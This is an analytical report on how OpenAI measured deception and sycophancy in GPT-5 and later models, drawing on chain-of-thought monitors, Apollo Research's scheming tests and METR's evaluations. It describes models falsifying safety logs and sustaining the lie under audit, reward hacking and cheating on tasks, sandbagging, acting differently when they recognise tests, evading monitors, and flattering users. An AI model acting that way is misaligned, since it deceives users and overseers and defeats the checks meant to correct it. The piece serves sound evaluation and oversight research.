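OpenAI's estimate of precision corresponds to the second row. The last row is unlikely, because OpenAI also sorted the flagged answers by type and would probably have noticed if nearly all of GPT-5's were honest. If the monitor misjudged the two models' honest answers equally often, more false alarms would mean that both models deceived less and that GPT-5 improved more on o3, so they would not undermine OpenAI's claim of progress.

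The true rate could instead be higher if the monitor's recall is below the estimated 84%. If the monitor caught only half of the deceptive answers in real traffic, at 81% precision, the true rate for gpt-5-thinking would be 3.4%. OpenAI could measure recall only on conversations that it already knew to be deceptive. If it identified them by reading chains of thought, it would have missed deception that leaves no trace there, and the 84% estimate would be too high.

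### What the 2.1% includes

Someone who read 50 of the reasoning model's answers a week would see about one flagged answer on average. If 1% of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users had each received one reasoning answer in a week, the monitor would have flagged about 147,000 of them.

OpenAI considers some of the flagged types of deception relatively minor and others more concerning. It sorted the flagged answers by type and found that gpt-5-thinking had a lower rate than o3 in every category but one, so the overall improvement did not come only from minor cases.

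In the exceptional category, the model did not cite sources even though its system prompt, the standing instructions that OpenAI places before a conversation, told it to. OpenAI says many of these cases had no relevant sources to cite. Such an answer breaks an instruction, but it probably does not misrepresent the model's reasoning or actions, as the card's definition of deception requires. Some of the 2.1% is therefore probably not deception by that definition.

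The rate also describes an unfinished model at one point in time, and even a finished model's rates can change after release. In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked several kinds of misbehavior in ChatGPT week by week. For the typical kind, the rate varied more while one model was in service than it changed from one model to the next. They caution that OpenAI also changed its system prompts during these periods, which may explain some of the variation.

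In the system card, OpenAI calls it "concerning" that, even after the new training, its "models might deceive users in a small fraction of interactions".

### The missing figure for the fast model

OpenAI did not publish a rate of flagged deception for gpt-5-main, which answered most questions in ChatGPT but writes no chain of thought for a monitor to read. In the system card, OpenAI acknowledges that models without readable reasoning may have similar problems with deception and that these are much harder to study.

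The launch post correctly attributes the 2.1% to "GPT‑5 reasoning responses", but a reader could easily mistake it for the rate across all of ChatGPT. If the reasoning model wrote one answer in ten, for example, the 2.1% would apply only to that tenth, and the rate for the rest would be unknown. There is also no comparison with GPT-4o to show whether the fast model had improved.

A rough figure for deception may have been possible even without a chain of thought. A monitor cannot then check whether an answer misrepresents the model's reasoning, but the system card's definition of deception also covers false claims about actions, and a log of tool use can show whether the model ran a search described in its answer.

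An experiment by Williams and colleagues gives some idea of how much accuracy would be lost if graders could not read the chain of thought. They had three later GPT-5 models answer prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and used graders to estimate how often each model would misbehave in real use. For deception and similar behavior, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.5 on average when the graders could read the chain of thought and 3.1 when they could not, a difference that was not statistically significant.

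The models in that experiment were all reasoning models, so the result may not carry over to gpt-5-main. An error of that size would be too large to distinguish 2.1% from 4.8%, but small enough to distinguish 2% from 20%. OpenAI's card does not give an estimate even that precise for the model most people were using.

### Whether the reasoning gives deception away

A monitor of this kind relies on the chain of thought being faithful, meaning that it reflects what led to the answer. The fall from 4.8% to 2.1% could therefore mean either that gpt-5-thinking deceived users less often than o3 or that its reasoning revealed less of the deception.

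At launch, OpenAI cited its commitment to keep its models' chains of thought as faithful and legible as possible. In April 2026 it added results to the system card from tests of "monitorability", or how well a monitor can infer from a model's reasoning what the model is doing. The suite has 13 evaluations in 24 settings. In some of them, testers change the prompt, for instance by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning that the hint influenced the answer. The score reflects both the cases the monitor catches and the harmless cases it correctly does not flag.

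On average, gpt-5-thinking scored higher than o3. Monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than those that saw only the model's actions and final answers, which supports OpenAI's choice of method.

OpenAI also tested "controllability", the model's ability to follow instructions about how it writes its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. Both gpt-5-thinking and o3 had little of this ability. That is reassuring, because a model that can't change its reasoning when asked is less likely to be able to deliberately hide something in it.

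These results make it less likely that GPT-5 merely hid more of its deception. If o3's reasoning was less revealing than GPT-5's, the monitor missed a larger share of o3's deception, and the real improvement was greater than the drop in flagged rates. GPT-5's better results with impossible coding tasks and broken browsing tools are also evidence of a real improvement, because a false claim of success there is visible in the answer itself.

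OpenAI found that monitorability generally improves as chains of thought get longer, but it advertised in the launch post that GPT-5 with thinking outperformed o3 while producing 50–80% less output. If GPT-5's reasoning in everyday conversations was also much shorter than o3's, the monitor had less reasoning to examine, and GPT-5 may have lost some of its advantage in monitorability. The monitorability scores also come from artificial tests, with gpt-5-thinking itself as the monitor, so they do not measure how much deception the production monitor missed in real conversations.

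### Later rates

The deception rate went back up after GPT-5. In its December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI reported a rate of 7.7% in production traffic for GPT-5.1 Thinking, more than three times GPT-5's rate and well above o3's. The rate for GPT-5.2 Thinking was 1.6%, which OpenAI described as slightly lower than GPT-5's.

Monitors reading chains of thought again produced these rates, this time from conversations in a pre-release trial of GPT-5.2 with users. OpenAI gives no precision or recall for the monitors here. It also writes that GPT-5.2 "was deceptive 1.6% of the time", so by then the card itself used the launch post's shorthand.

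OpenAI does not explain GPT-5.1's high rate in that card, but "calculator hacking", a behavior that appeared with that model, may have contributed. Williams and colleagues report that the model used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had performed a search, and they call the behavior relatively prevalent.

A second test in the December card fits this kind of explanation. It used prompts chosen because similar ones had led to deception before. GPT-5.1's deception rate on them was 11.8%, only about one and a half times its rate in ordinary traffic, while GPT-5.2's was 5.4%, more than three times its ordinary rate. GPT-5.1's deception was evidently less confined than GPT-5.2's to the situations OpenAI already knew to be difficult.

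Williams and colleagues also published separate production rates for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They used gpt-5-thinking to grade the latest answer in each sampled conversation. The table gives the number of flagged answers per 100,000 in each category that involves deception or a related evasion.

| Category | What counts | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | Presenting information as true when the reasoning indicates that it is not | 268 | 322 |
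| Misrepresented work | Claiming to have completed a task or answered a question without doing so | 256 | 259 |
| Concealed uncertainty | Presenting uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete | 244 | 247 |
| Lying about tools | Misstating what a tool returned or inventing its results | 65 | 207 |
| Invented experiences | Claiming first-hand experiences, possessions or contacts in the physical world | 49 | 35 |
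| Needless confirmation | Asking for unnecessary confirmation instead of doing the task | 45 | 18 |
| Background work | Claiming to be working in the background | 16 | 8 |
| Calculator hacking | Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11 | 35 |

The categories add up to about 0.95% of answers for GPT-5.2 and 1.13% for GPT-5.4. One answer can belong to several categories, so the share with any of these faults may be lower. False statements about tools changed the most, roughly tripling.

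The 0.95% is well below the 1.6% that OpenAI reported for the same model in December. Williams and colleagues used refined category definitions and a later sample of conversations. They also excluded business customers, API use, the coding tool Codex and any conversation with an attached file. Such changes can evidently move the rate by more than the 0.5-point gap between GPT-5 (2.1%) and GPT-5.2 (1.6%), so GPT-5.4's 1.13% is not evidence that it deceived users half as often as GPT-5.

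OpenAI's system cards for the next two models contain forecasts. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI took recent conversations with GPT-5.2, had the new model rewrite the last answer in each, and graded the results. It used the estimates mainly to check that no category had become much worse. Williams and colleagues later compared an improved version of this forecast with results after release. The forecast was close for false statements about tools (198 predicted per 100,000, 207 observed) but far too low for fabricated facts (127 predicted, 322 observed) and calculator hacking (1.7 predicted, 35 observed).

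OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 had higher rates than GPT-5.4 in some categories and lower rates in others. Fabricated facts appeared to increase, but OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from the conversations caused false alarms. A grader could mistake an altered name or date for a fabrication. OpenAI also warns that the estimates are probably meaningfully biased.

In the web version of the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI also reports somewhat lower monitorability than for GPT-5, meaning that the model's reasoning is a less dependable guide to its behavior. In some tests of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, GPT-5.2's chain of thought clearly stated that it should not use a hint, yet the model still became more likely to choose a wrong answer. A monitor that took this reasoning at face value would find nothing wrong. If the production monitor's recall had fallen from 84% to 64%, GPT-5.2's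 flagged rate of 1.6% would represent as much deception as GPT-5's 2.1%. Nothing in the card indicates so large a fall, but the possibility of lower recall makes the slight improvement on GPT-5 weak evidence that deception declined.

GPT-5.4 scored slightly better than GPT-5.2 but still below GPT-5, and OpenAI called monitorability fragile. GPT-5.5's overall score was comparable to those of its predecessors. But in one set of health questions, OpenAI found that the model was wary of a patient's self-diagnosis in its reasoning but was more likely to adopt it in its answer.

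In the September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported a clearer decline in how well the chain of thought can be monitored. Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests without being detected and sometimes get past the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from adversarial tests, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. Even so, a low rate of flagged deception would be weaker evidence of honesty for a model like Astra than it was for GPT-5.

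In 2026, OpenAI also disclosed incidents of misbehavior by its AI agents, including one involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. After that incident, it tightened its controls on training and testing. For Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks and graded misbehavior by severity, whereas the 2.1% figure for GPT-5 did not separate cases by severity. Astra received about 53% fewer flags than Sol at the higher severity levels. Most of the misbehavior in that setting came from overeagerness and from reading users' permissions too broadly, so the result is not an updated version of GPT-5's deception rate.

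## Deception tests by outside evaluators

OpenAI itself ran the tests behind its launch claims, but two outside groups also examined gpt-5-thinking before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend, found the model about half as deceptive as o3 on average. In one test, though, it falsified safety readings far more often than o3. METR, a nonprofit that assesses whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, mainly measured how much the model could do on its own, and caught it cheating during those tests. Both groups found that the model sometimes recognized when it was being tested, which makes its good behavior in the tests harder to interpret.

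### Scenarios built to provoke deception

According to OpenAI's summary in the system card, Apollo used 26 evaluations with more than 180 scenarios and over 4,600 runs in total. GPT-5 took a deceptive action in about 4% of runs and o3 in about 8%. A "helpful-only" version of GPT-5, which OpenAI trained for testing without teaching it to refuse requests, did so in 28%. The gap between the two versions of GPT-5 suggests that safety training accounts for much of the released model's honesty in these tests.

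Apollo looked for covert actions. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), a post about earlier joint work with Apollo, defines these as "deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information". This is stricter than the system card's definition of deception, which does not mention intent. Apollo had limited access to GPT-5's chain of thought and found deceptive reasoning before the covert actions, so they were not simply mistakes.

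In a March 2026 study of o3, OpenAI describes several scenarios from the joint work. In one, the model fills in a private survey that will determine what it may do in a later deployment. It must then send a copy to a safety board that will deny it upgrades if the answers look too power-seeking, so it has a reason to alter the copy. In another, the model learns that it will lose some of its abilities if it scores high on a set of questions, which gives it a reason to answer badly on purpose.

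Few ChatGPT users create situations like these, so the 4% is not an estimate for ordinary conversations. OpenAI makes this point in the card, where it contrasts Apollo's rates with the 2.1% its own monitor flagged in real traffic. The rates also depend on the mix of scenarios. If Apollo had doubled the size of its test by adding scenarios in which neither model deceived, both rates would have halved, but GPT-5 would still have deceived half as often as o3. The comparison between the models is therefore more informative than either rate.

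### The revised rates

Apollo Research later revised its figures. Its *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports averages across 24 environments, which seem to be what OpenAI calls evaluations in the card.

| Source | GPT-5 | o3 | Helpful-only GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | About 4% | About 8% | 28% |
| Apollo's revision | 2.46% | 5.12% | 28.36% |

Apollo attributes the lower numbers to a stricter definition of a covert action in one environment, the Impossible Coding Task. This task gives the model a software problem it cannot solve and tests whether it submits code with a false claim to have solved it. GPT-5's covert-action rate was 57% under the old definition and 2.1% under the new one.

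Apollo does not spell out the two definitions, but they could differ so much because of how they treat omissions. If a model submits a partial workaround and describes what the code does without mentioning that the original problem remains, a broad definition might count the omission as covert, while a strict one might require a false statement.

This scoring decision alone is enough to explain the revision. If the 24 environments are weighted equally, a drop of 54.9 points in one lowers the average by 2.3 points, more than the fall of about 1.5 points in GPT-5's published rate. The difference may come from a change in averaging method, since the card reports a share of all runs and Apollo's post reports an average across environments.

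OpenAI's own test with impossible coding tasks gave GPT-5 a deception rate of 17%, though it used different tasks and scoring. Published rates for GPT-5 on this general kind of task run from 2.1% to 57%, so a reader who saw only one of them could be misled about how often the model lies about its code.

The revision changed the comparison between the models much less. GPT-5's rate was half of o3's before the revision and 48% of it afterwards. The helpful-only version's rate hardly changed, which is odd if Apollo also rescored that version's coding runs. Perhaps it made outright false claims that counted under either definition, but Apollo does not discuss this.

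OpenAI's September 2025 post on scheming gives a third figure for o3's rate, 13%, again on 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. The post does not explain why this differs from the 8% in the system card. The work in the post predates GPT-5, so the scoring or the version of o3 may have been different. Comparing GPT-5's 4% with the 13% would give a reduction of 69% instead of 50%, so only rates from the same publication are safe to compare.

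The same post also reports that OpenAI gave o3 extra training against scheming, which cut its covert actions from 13% to 0.4%. On a separate set of realistic chat prompts that might lead a model to deceive, the training reduced deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI used different methods for the two measurements and does not fully understand why the second improvement was so much smaller. Still, a large gain on Apollo's scenarios evidently may not bring an equal gain in conversation.

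### Log falsification

One of Apollo's tests, log falsification, goes against the general trend. It gives the model one tool for taking a measurement and another for reporting it to an auditor. The true reading is over a required limit, and reporting it could lead regulators to shut the organization down. The model can do its job honestly, but doing so will defeat the goal in its system prompt.

Apollo varied how forcefully the prompt stated that goal. The weak version might give the model the goal of keeping an aircraft in service. The strong version adds that this is the model's only goal and the only measure of its success. Apollo recorded whether the model reported a false value and whether it stood by it during an audit.

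| Behavior | GPT-5 | o3 | Helpful-only GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal: reported a false value | 3% | 0% | 93% |
| Weak goal: stood by it in the audit | 3% | 0% | 93% |
| Strong goal: reported a false value | 21% | 1% | 99% |
| Strong goal: stood by it in the audit | 18% | 1% | 99% |

With the strong goal, GPT-5 falsified the reading in about one run in five, and in roughly six out of seven of those runs it kept lying when audited. Apollo does not give the number of runs. If there were only about a hundred, chance could explain the difference between 3% and 0%, but not the difference between 21% and 1%.

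When GPT-5 lied under a strong goal, it usually reasoned openly in its chain of thought that the goal in the system prompt overrode its default policy of honesty. Under a weak goal, it often built a convoluted excuse for the lie. In one run, it had to report a refrigerator's temperature, so it invented a backup refrigerator and made up a temperature for that. Apollo saw other rationalizations of this kind, in which GPT-5 recognized elsewhere in its reasoning that the action was deceptive.

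The strong prompt did not tell GPT-5 to falsify anything, but the deception rate rose about sixfold (from 3.4% to 20.7% before rounding) when only the wording of the goal changed. That increase gives some support to the defense that the prompt practically ordered the model to lie, and that the result shows too much obedience to the operator rather than a tendency to deceive. Still, an auditor who receives a false reading is no safer because the model was obedient, and companies that build products on GPT-5 write their own instructions, some of which will be forceful.

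o3's near-perfect score also needs some context. In its March 2026 study, OpenAI ran the same test on a version of o3 from late in its capabilities training, before any safety training. That version misbehaved in 95.2% of runs, and the released o3 in 0.7%. Helpful-only GPT-5 was just as bad, so safety training seems to have produced nearly all of the honesty in both models, and it worked better for o3 on this test. OpenAI could not tell whether o3 had learned to be honest for the right reasons or had merely stopped writing down its thoughts about how the test might be scored, which fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7%.

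These results do not refute OpenAI's launch claims. Its "across the board" comparison with o3 referred to its own tests with impossible tasks and missing inputs, and GPT-5 also deceived less on average in Apollo's tests. But on the livestream, OpenAI called GPT-5 "significantly less deceptive" without qualification, and a listener would not have guessed that GPT-5 lied far more often than o3 in one situation.

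OpenAI trained GPT-5 to admit when it could not complete a task. In the log falsification test, the model can complete the task but may be tempted to lie because of what will happen if it tells the truth. Training a model to admit failure may do little to keep it honest when the truth is inconvenient. This is an inference from one test, and o3 did enough worse than GPT-5 on the others that its average deception rate was twice as high. Still, if Apollo counted the strong-goal version as one of its 24 environments, that version alone accounts for about 0.9 percentage points of GPT-5's 2.46% average, or more than a third.

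### Awareness of being tested

Apollo also searched GPT-5's chain of thought for signs that the model recognized it was being tested, and distinguished two kinds of awareness. Grader awareness means reasoning about the scenario's purpose or which behavior it rewards. Alignment-evaluation awareness is a special case in which the model reasons that the scenario is testing its honesty or ethics. Apollo had o3 read the samples, and a sample counted as showing awareness if it contained a single relevant remark.

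| Kind of awareness | All samples | Samples with a covert action |
|---|---|---|
| Grader awareness | 48.0% | 72.4% |
| Alignment-evaluation awareness | 14.4% | 7.2% |

Based on these shares, GPT-5 was less than half as likely to act covertly in samples where it recognized an alignment test as in those where it did not. But it was almost three times as likely to act covertly in samples with any reasoning about grading as in those with none.

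OpenAI's card, which used an earlier version of this analysis, cited the lower awareness in samples where GPT-5 acted covertly as some evidence that the model partly adjusted its behavior to whether it thought it was being evaluated. Apollo has since withdrawn that interpretation. Across all 3,110 samples in the new analysis, recognizing an alignment test still had a statistically significant but tiny negative correlation with acting covertly (*r* = −0.051), which Apollo traced to differences between environments.

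For example, suppose one environment is obviously a test of ethics but offers little temptation, so the model often recognizes it and never lies. Another looks like ordinary work and is very tempting, so the model never recognizes it and often lies. Pooling the two produces a negative correlation between recognition and lying, even though recognition made no difference in either environment. The Impossible Coding Task was a real example of the second kind. GPT-5 rarely recognized it as an alignment test and had a 57% covert-action rate on it under the old definition, so rescoring that environment weakened the correlation.

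Within individual environments, Apollo generally found no significant relationship between GPT-5 recognizing a test and acting covertly. The exception was a test of whether the model secretly breaks a rule. There, GPT-5 was more likely to act covertly in samples where it recognized the test (*r* = 0.271). Apollo attributes this to the model reasoning much more about the ethical conflict before breaking the rule, which gave it more occasions to mention that it might be in a test.

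So the correlation is no longer good evidence that GPT-5 behaved well because it noticed the tests, but it is not good evidence against that explanation either. The analysis covers only awareness that the model put into words, and Apollo Research still says it cannot rule out that GPT-5 behaves better in evaluations than in real use.

Experiments are more informative than correlations here, and OpenAI and Apollo had already run one on models older than GPT-5. They edited the models' chains of thought partway through a task. Inserting remarks about being in an evaluation made covert actions less common, and removing such remarks made them more common, so recognizing a test did influence those models' behavior. Apollo wanted to repeat the experiment on GPT-5 but had not done so when it published its revision.

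Reasoning about graders seems to be much rarer in real use. In its March 2026 study, OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.03% of model turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic, compared with 48% of GPT-5's samples in Apollo's tests. The figures are not directly comparable, because one counts single turns and the other whole runs, and OpenAI does not attribute the traffic to GPT-5. These differences probably do not explain the whole gap, though. Apollo's scenarios look more like tests to the models than everyday requests do.

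A model can think about a grader and still act honestly. OpenAI now draws this distinction in the GPT-6 Astra card, which reserves the term "oversight gaming" for cases in which a model acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the test result. Apollo's 48% also includes harmless cases, and there is no figure for how many of GPT-5's honest runs were honest because the model was thinking about a grader.

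### METR's evaluation

METR had access to GPT-5 for three weeks. It mainly measured the model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that a model completes half the time. It estimated 2 hours 15 minutes for GPT-5 and 1 hour 30 minutes for o3. METR also checked for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), which would make the estimate too low, and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in a task to score without doing the work), which would make it too high.

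METR found reward hacking in GPT-5. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) mentions "many cases of the model cheating", which an automated review of the model's reasoning helped detect. The report gives no rate and no comparison with o3, so it neither supports nor contradicts OpenAI's claim of improvement.

A dataset that METR (2025) released in October includes examples of such cheating, although METR does not attribute them to GPT-5. One model had to make a training script run faster while still training a language model. It skipped the training and submitted a link to the original model as its result. Another wrote its own answers to train on, despite instructions not to train on handwritten answers. As with the cheating in ImpossibleBench, this is deception under OpenAI's definition only if the model misrepresents what it did.

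METR confirmed reward hacking in 14 of 385 runs, or about 4%, when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released three months after GPT-5. Counting those runs as successes instead of failures raised the model's time horizon from about 2 hours 40 minutes to about 3 hours 50 minutes.

METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be able to significantly mislead researchers about its abilities by sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). A monitor based on o4-mini reviewed 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. If the monitor would have caught 80% of cases, this result would put the true rate below about 0.5% of runs.

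The 80% is a guess based on METR's October dataset, where the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of runs with misbehavior and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest. METR found no severe natural examples of sandbagging to include, so it mostly instructed a model to underperform, and it warns that these cases are often obvious. It also found that monitors needed access to the chain of thought to detect sandbagging well, because a deliberately poor answer may look the same as a genuine failure. A model that underperformed without writing down its plan could therefore have gone undetected.

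When people read GPT-5's reasoning themselves, they found that it sometimes reasoned that it was in an evaluation and even changed its approach to suit the type of evaluation. In one run, it correctly identified its task as the "well-known Metr 'Fix Embedding' challenge". In others, it named the wrong organization, such as Redwood Research, another AI safety group. That may not always have been an error, because OpenAI later found that a version of o3 used the word "Redwood" for almost anything connected with AI safety or testing.

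METR did not use rigorous countermeasures against sandbagging and acknowledged that a capable enough model could have undermined its tests. It relied partly on GPT-5's modest abilities, since consistently faking the results without detection would have required an unlikely jump in ability over other models of the time. It also relied on answers from OpenAI, which said it had not suppressed relevant abilities or put direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR said this information made it much more confident than in earlier evaluations. METR's conclusion is therefore less independent than it may appear in the card's section on outside testing.

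METR acknowledges such limits. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, it says that it had not verified OpenAI's similar assurances about that model and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust oversight. It adds that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information, though OpenAI's review did not change any. METR also noted in the GPT-5 card that it received access too late to prevent some of the dangers it was assessing, such as sabotage by a model already in use inside OpenAI.

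The same report also describes a small test in which METR ran GPT-5 ten times in each of three simulated workplace scenarios where a model can blackmail someone, leak information or let a person die. GPT-5 did none of these things in any of the 30 runs. That is encouraging, but 30 clean runs are compatible with a true rate as high as 10%. METR also did not have access to the model's reasoning in these runs, so it could not check whether GPT-5 had recognized the scenarios.

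### Later models

Apollo Research continued to test OpenAI's models. According to its *Scheming research*, GPT-5.2 was broadly comparable to other recent models, and GPT-5.4 had low rates of covert deception, sandbagging and sabotage. But models recognizing that they were being tested became a larger problem across the industry. In May 2026, Apollo reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen.

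Both groups had difficulty testing GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026. METR (2026) began its usual measurement but found that the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* also reports that the model mentioned being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5 had. Apollo cautioned that the model could have been less aware of tests, or its awareness could have been less visible.

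Forkast, a news site, chose the second explanation and concluded that the model had learned to hide its awareness. Forkast's evidence was that the model reasoned about grading criteria more often than its predecessor did at equal reasoning effort. But Apollo could see that reasoning, so it is not evidence that the model was hiding anything.

METR based its 2025 conclusion about GPT-5 partly on the belief that models could not yet reliably and deliberately underperform without being detected. GPT-6 Astra has since done so when instructed to, so the conclusion cannot be assumed to apply to OpenAI's newer models.

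## Sycophancy and the weaker safety results of the fast model

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said one likely cause was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers.

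OpenAI reported much less sycophancy in GPT-5 than in GPT-4o, and outside tests partly support this. But the fast model, gpt-5-main, did worse than GPT-4o on some other safety tests, and OpenAI left this out of the launch post.

### The offline test

OpenAI gave each model the same set of messages and scored the replies for sycophancy. The messages resembled ordinary ChatGPT conversations, but OpenAI chose ones that could draw out a bad response.

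| Model | Sycophancy score (lower is better) | Reduction from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.145 | |
| gpt-5-main | 0.052 | 64% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.040 | 72% |

These numbers come from a table in the system card. OpenAI accidentally swaps two of them in the text above the table, writing that gpt-5-main did nearly three times better than GPT-4o, "scoring 0.145 and 0.052, respectively".

In the launch post, OpenAI wrote that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6%. In the system card, it reports scores "reflecting the level of sycophancy", which need not be shares of replies. An average of 0.145 could mean that 14.5% of GPT-4o's replies scored 1 and the rest 0, that 29% scored 0.5 and the rest 0, or that nearly all were slightly sycophantic. The post's wording is right if every reply scored either 0 or 1, but OpenAI does not say whether they did.

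The reduction is the same on either reading. The post's "less than 6%" understates it, since the actual figures are 5.2% and 4.0%.

The baseline is a bigger problem for the reasoning model. OpenAI normally compares gpt-5-thinking with o3, but here it gives no score for o3. The 72% figure therefore comes from comparing a reasoning model with a fast one, GPT-4o, and o3 may already have been much less sycophantic than GPT-4o.

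### The score as a training reward

To make GPT-5 less sycophantic, OpenAI scored the model's replies to representative conversations during training and used the scores as a reward. The offline test therefore measures something close to what OpenAI trained the model to do. GPT-4o seems not to have had this training, because OpenAI mentions only withdrawing the update and changing the system prompt as remedies for that model.

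As with the deception tests, this overlap between training and testing makes a low score harder to interpret. Suppose a user plans to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant. A grader might penalize "What a brilliant idea!", and the model might learn to drop the praise but still tell the user to go ahead. Its score would improve without its advice getting any better. With a better grader, the model might learn to point out the risk.

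OpenAI does not describe the grader or report a human check of it. It also does not say whether the same grader was used in training, or whether the test messages were kept out of the training data. The improvement is probably real, since a reduction of almost two thirds would be hard to get from a change of phrasing alone if the grader was reasonably accurate, but the size of the improvement is less certain.

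OpenAI's experience with its April update is another reason for caution. Offline tests of the update generally looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and had no specific test for sycophancy at the time. It did test GPT-5 for sycophancy, but that test produced only a single number.

### Early results from live traffic

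OpenAI also compared gpt-5-main with GPT-4o in early A/B tests, which give some users the new model and others the old one. In a random sample of replies, it found that sycophancy was 69% less common with gpt-5-main for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The launch post omits both figures, although they come from real use and are better than the offline result.

The card gives no absolute rates. A 69% reduction could be a fall from 10% of replies to 3.1%, which would mean 69 fewer sycophantic replies per thousand. It could also be a fall from 0.1% to 0.03%, a reduction of less than one reply per thousand. OpenAI calls the measurement preliminary and does not give the sample size, so the gap between free and paying users may be due to chance.

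Live traffic removes one weakness of the offline test, because users write the messages and OpenAI cannot have trained on them beforehand. It does not remove possible blind spots in the grader, which would affect both results if OpenAI used the same grader again.

### Independent tests

Two outside tests used long conversations with a simulated user who was losing touch with reality. The first was AI researcher Sam Paech's Spiral-Bench, which The Decoder described in *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*. Another language model, Kimi-K2, played a trusting, easily influenced person in 30 conversations of 20 turns each. Models gained points for contradicting harmful statements or recommending professional help, and lost points for flattery or affirming delusions.

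GPT-5 came first with 87 points out of 100, but it was also the judge, so it may have favored its own style. Paech called GPT-4o a "glazer", slang for a flatterer, for replies such as "You're not crazy. You're not paranoid. You're awake." o3 scored above 86, which suggests the reasoning model had little room to improve on its predecessor here.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an audit from April 2026, used a similar method but added human graders. It tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 in ChatGPT and through the API, with 14 opening messages for each combination. Two people and a GPT-5 judge graded all 1,120 turns. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and reinforced delusions less. But the same models behaved quite differently through the API, so API tests are an uncertain guide to what ChatGPT users saw.

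Results on personal advice were much less favorable. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. The prompts included one set of about 3,000 requests for advice and another of about 6,500 statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as lying to a partner. The main measure counts only replies that clearly endorse or reject the user's action, because human graders could not reliably tell implicit endorsement from neutrality.

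That measure leaves out most replies. The second and fourth rows below, calculated from the same data, put them back.

| Replies that clearly endorse the user's action | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Advice, as a share of clear verdicts | 91.3% | 90.9% |
| Advice, as a share of all replies | 19% | 39% |
| Harmful acts, as a share of clear verdicts | 67.4% | 56.6% |
| Harmful acts, as a share of all replies | 15% | 4% |

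When the two models gave a clear verdict on a request for advice, they favored the user equally strongly, and GPT-5 gave such verdicts about twice as often. Human advisers endorsed the user in only 39% of their clear verdicts. In replies about harmful acts, GPT-5 endorsed the user far less often than the other model, but it also clearly objected less often (in 3% of replies, compared with 7%) and mostly avoided judging. When one user resolved not to do anything they didn't have to, GPT-5 replied, "That's a powerful realization."

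Cheng and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, while OpenAI compared GPT-5 with the latest version. Endorsing someone's plan also isn't always sycophantic, since many plans are fine. Still, a reader of the launch post would not have expected GPT-5 to match GPT-4o on advice.

In a third kind of test, *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) altered 504 mathematics competition problems so that each asked for a proof of a false statement. GPT-5 "proved" the false statement 29% of the time, the lowest rate of the ten models tested, compared with 46.6% for o4-mini. Much of this may reflect a lack of ability rather than sycophancy. On problems that required a proof, GPT-5 accepted the false version in 21.5% of cases where it could solve the original and in 47.7% where it could not. Petrov and colleagues did not test GPT-4o, and they ran GPT-5 at maximum reasoning effort,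 so the result does not apply to the fast model.

These results vary partly because "sycophancy" covers several behaviors. Syco-bench has separate tests for siding with the user in an argument, copying the user's opinions, preferring ideas attributed to the user and playing along with delusions. Scores on the four tests are only weakly related, so OpenAI's score of 0.052 may fairly measure one of these behaviors without predicting the others well.

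### The warmer personality

Many users disliked the less effusive model. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that they found it cold, more like an "overworked secretary" than a friend, and that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days.

Later in August, OpenAI made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* quotes the company's announcement on X, which promised small touches such as "Good question" and "Great start", "not flattery". OpenAI said its internal tests found no rise in sycophancy compared with the previous personality, but gave no figures. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* pointed out that OpenAI had not explained how praising users' inputs differs from sycophancy.

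Saying "Good question" before a frank answer does little harm, while politely endorsing a bad plan may do a lot. But praise given regardless of merit is still flattery in the ordinary sense, and a test that finds no increase in sycophancy after such praise is added may not be counting it. The launch scores also describe a personality that OpenAI soon changed. OpenAI gave no sycophancy score for the new one in its October addendum to the system card or its November card for GPT-5.1.

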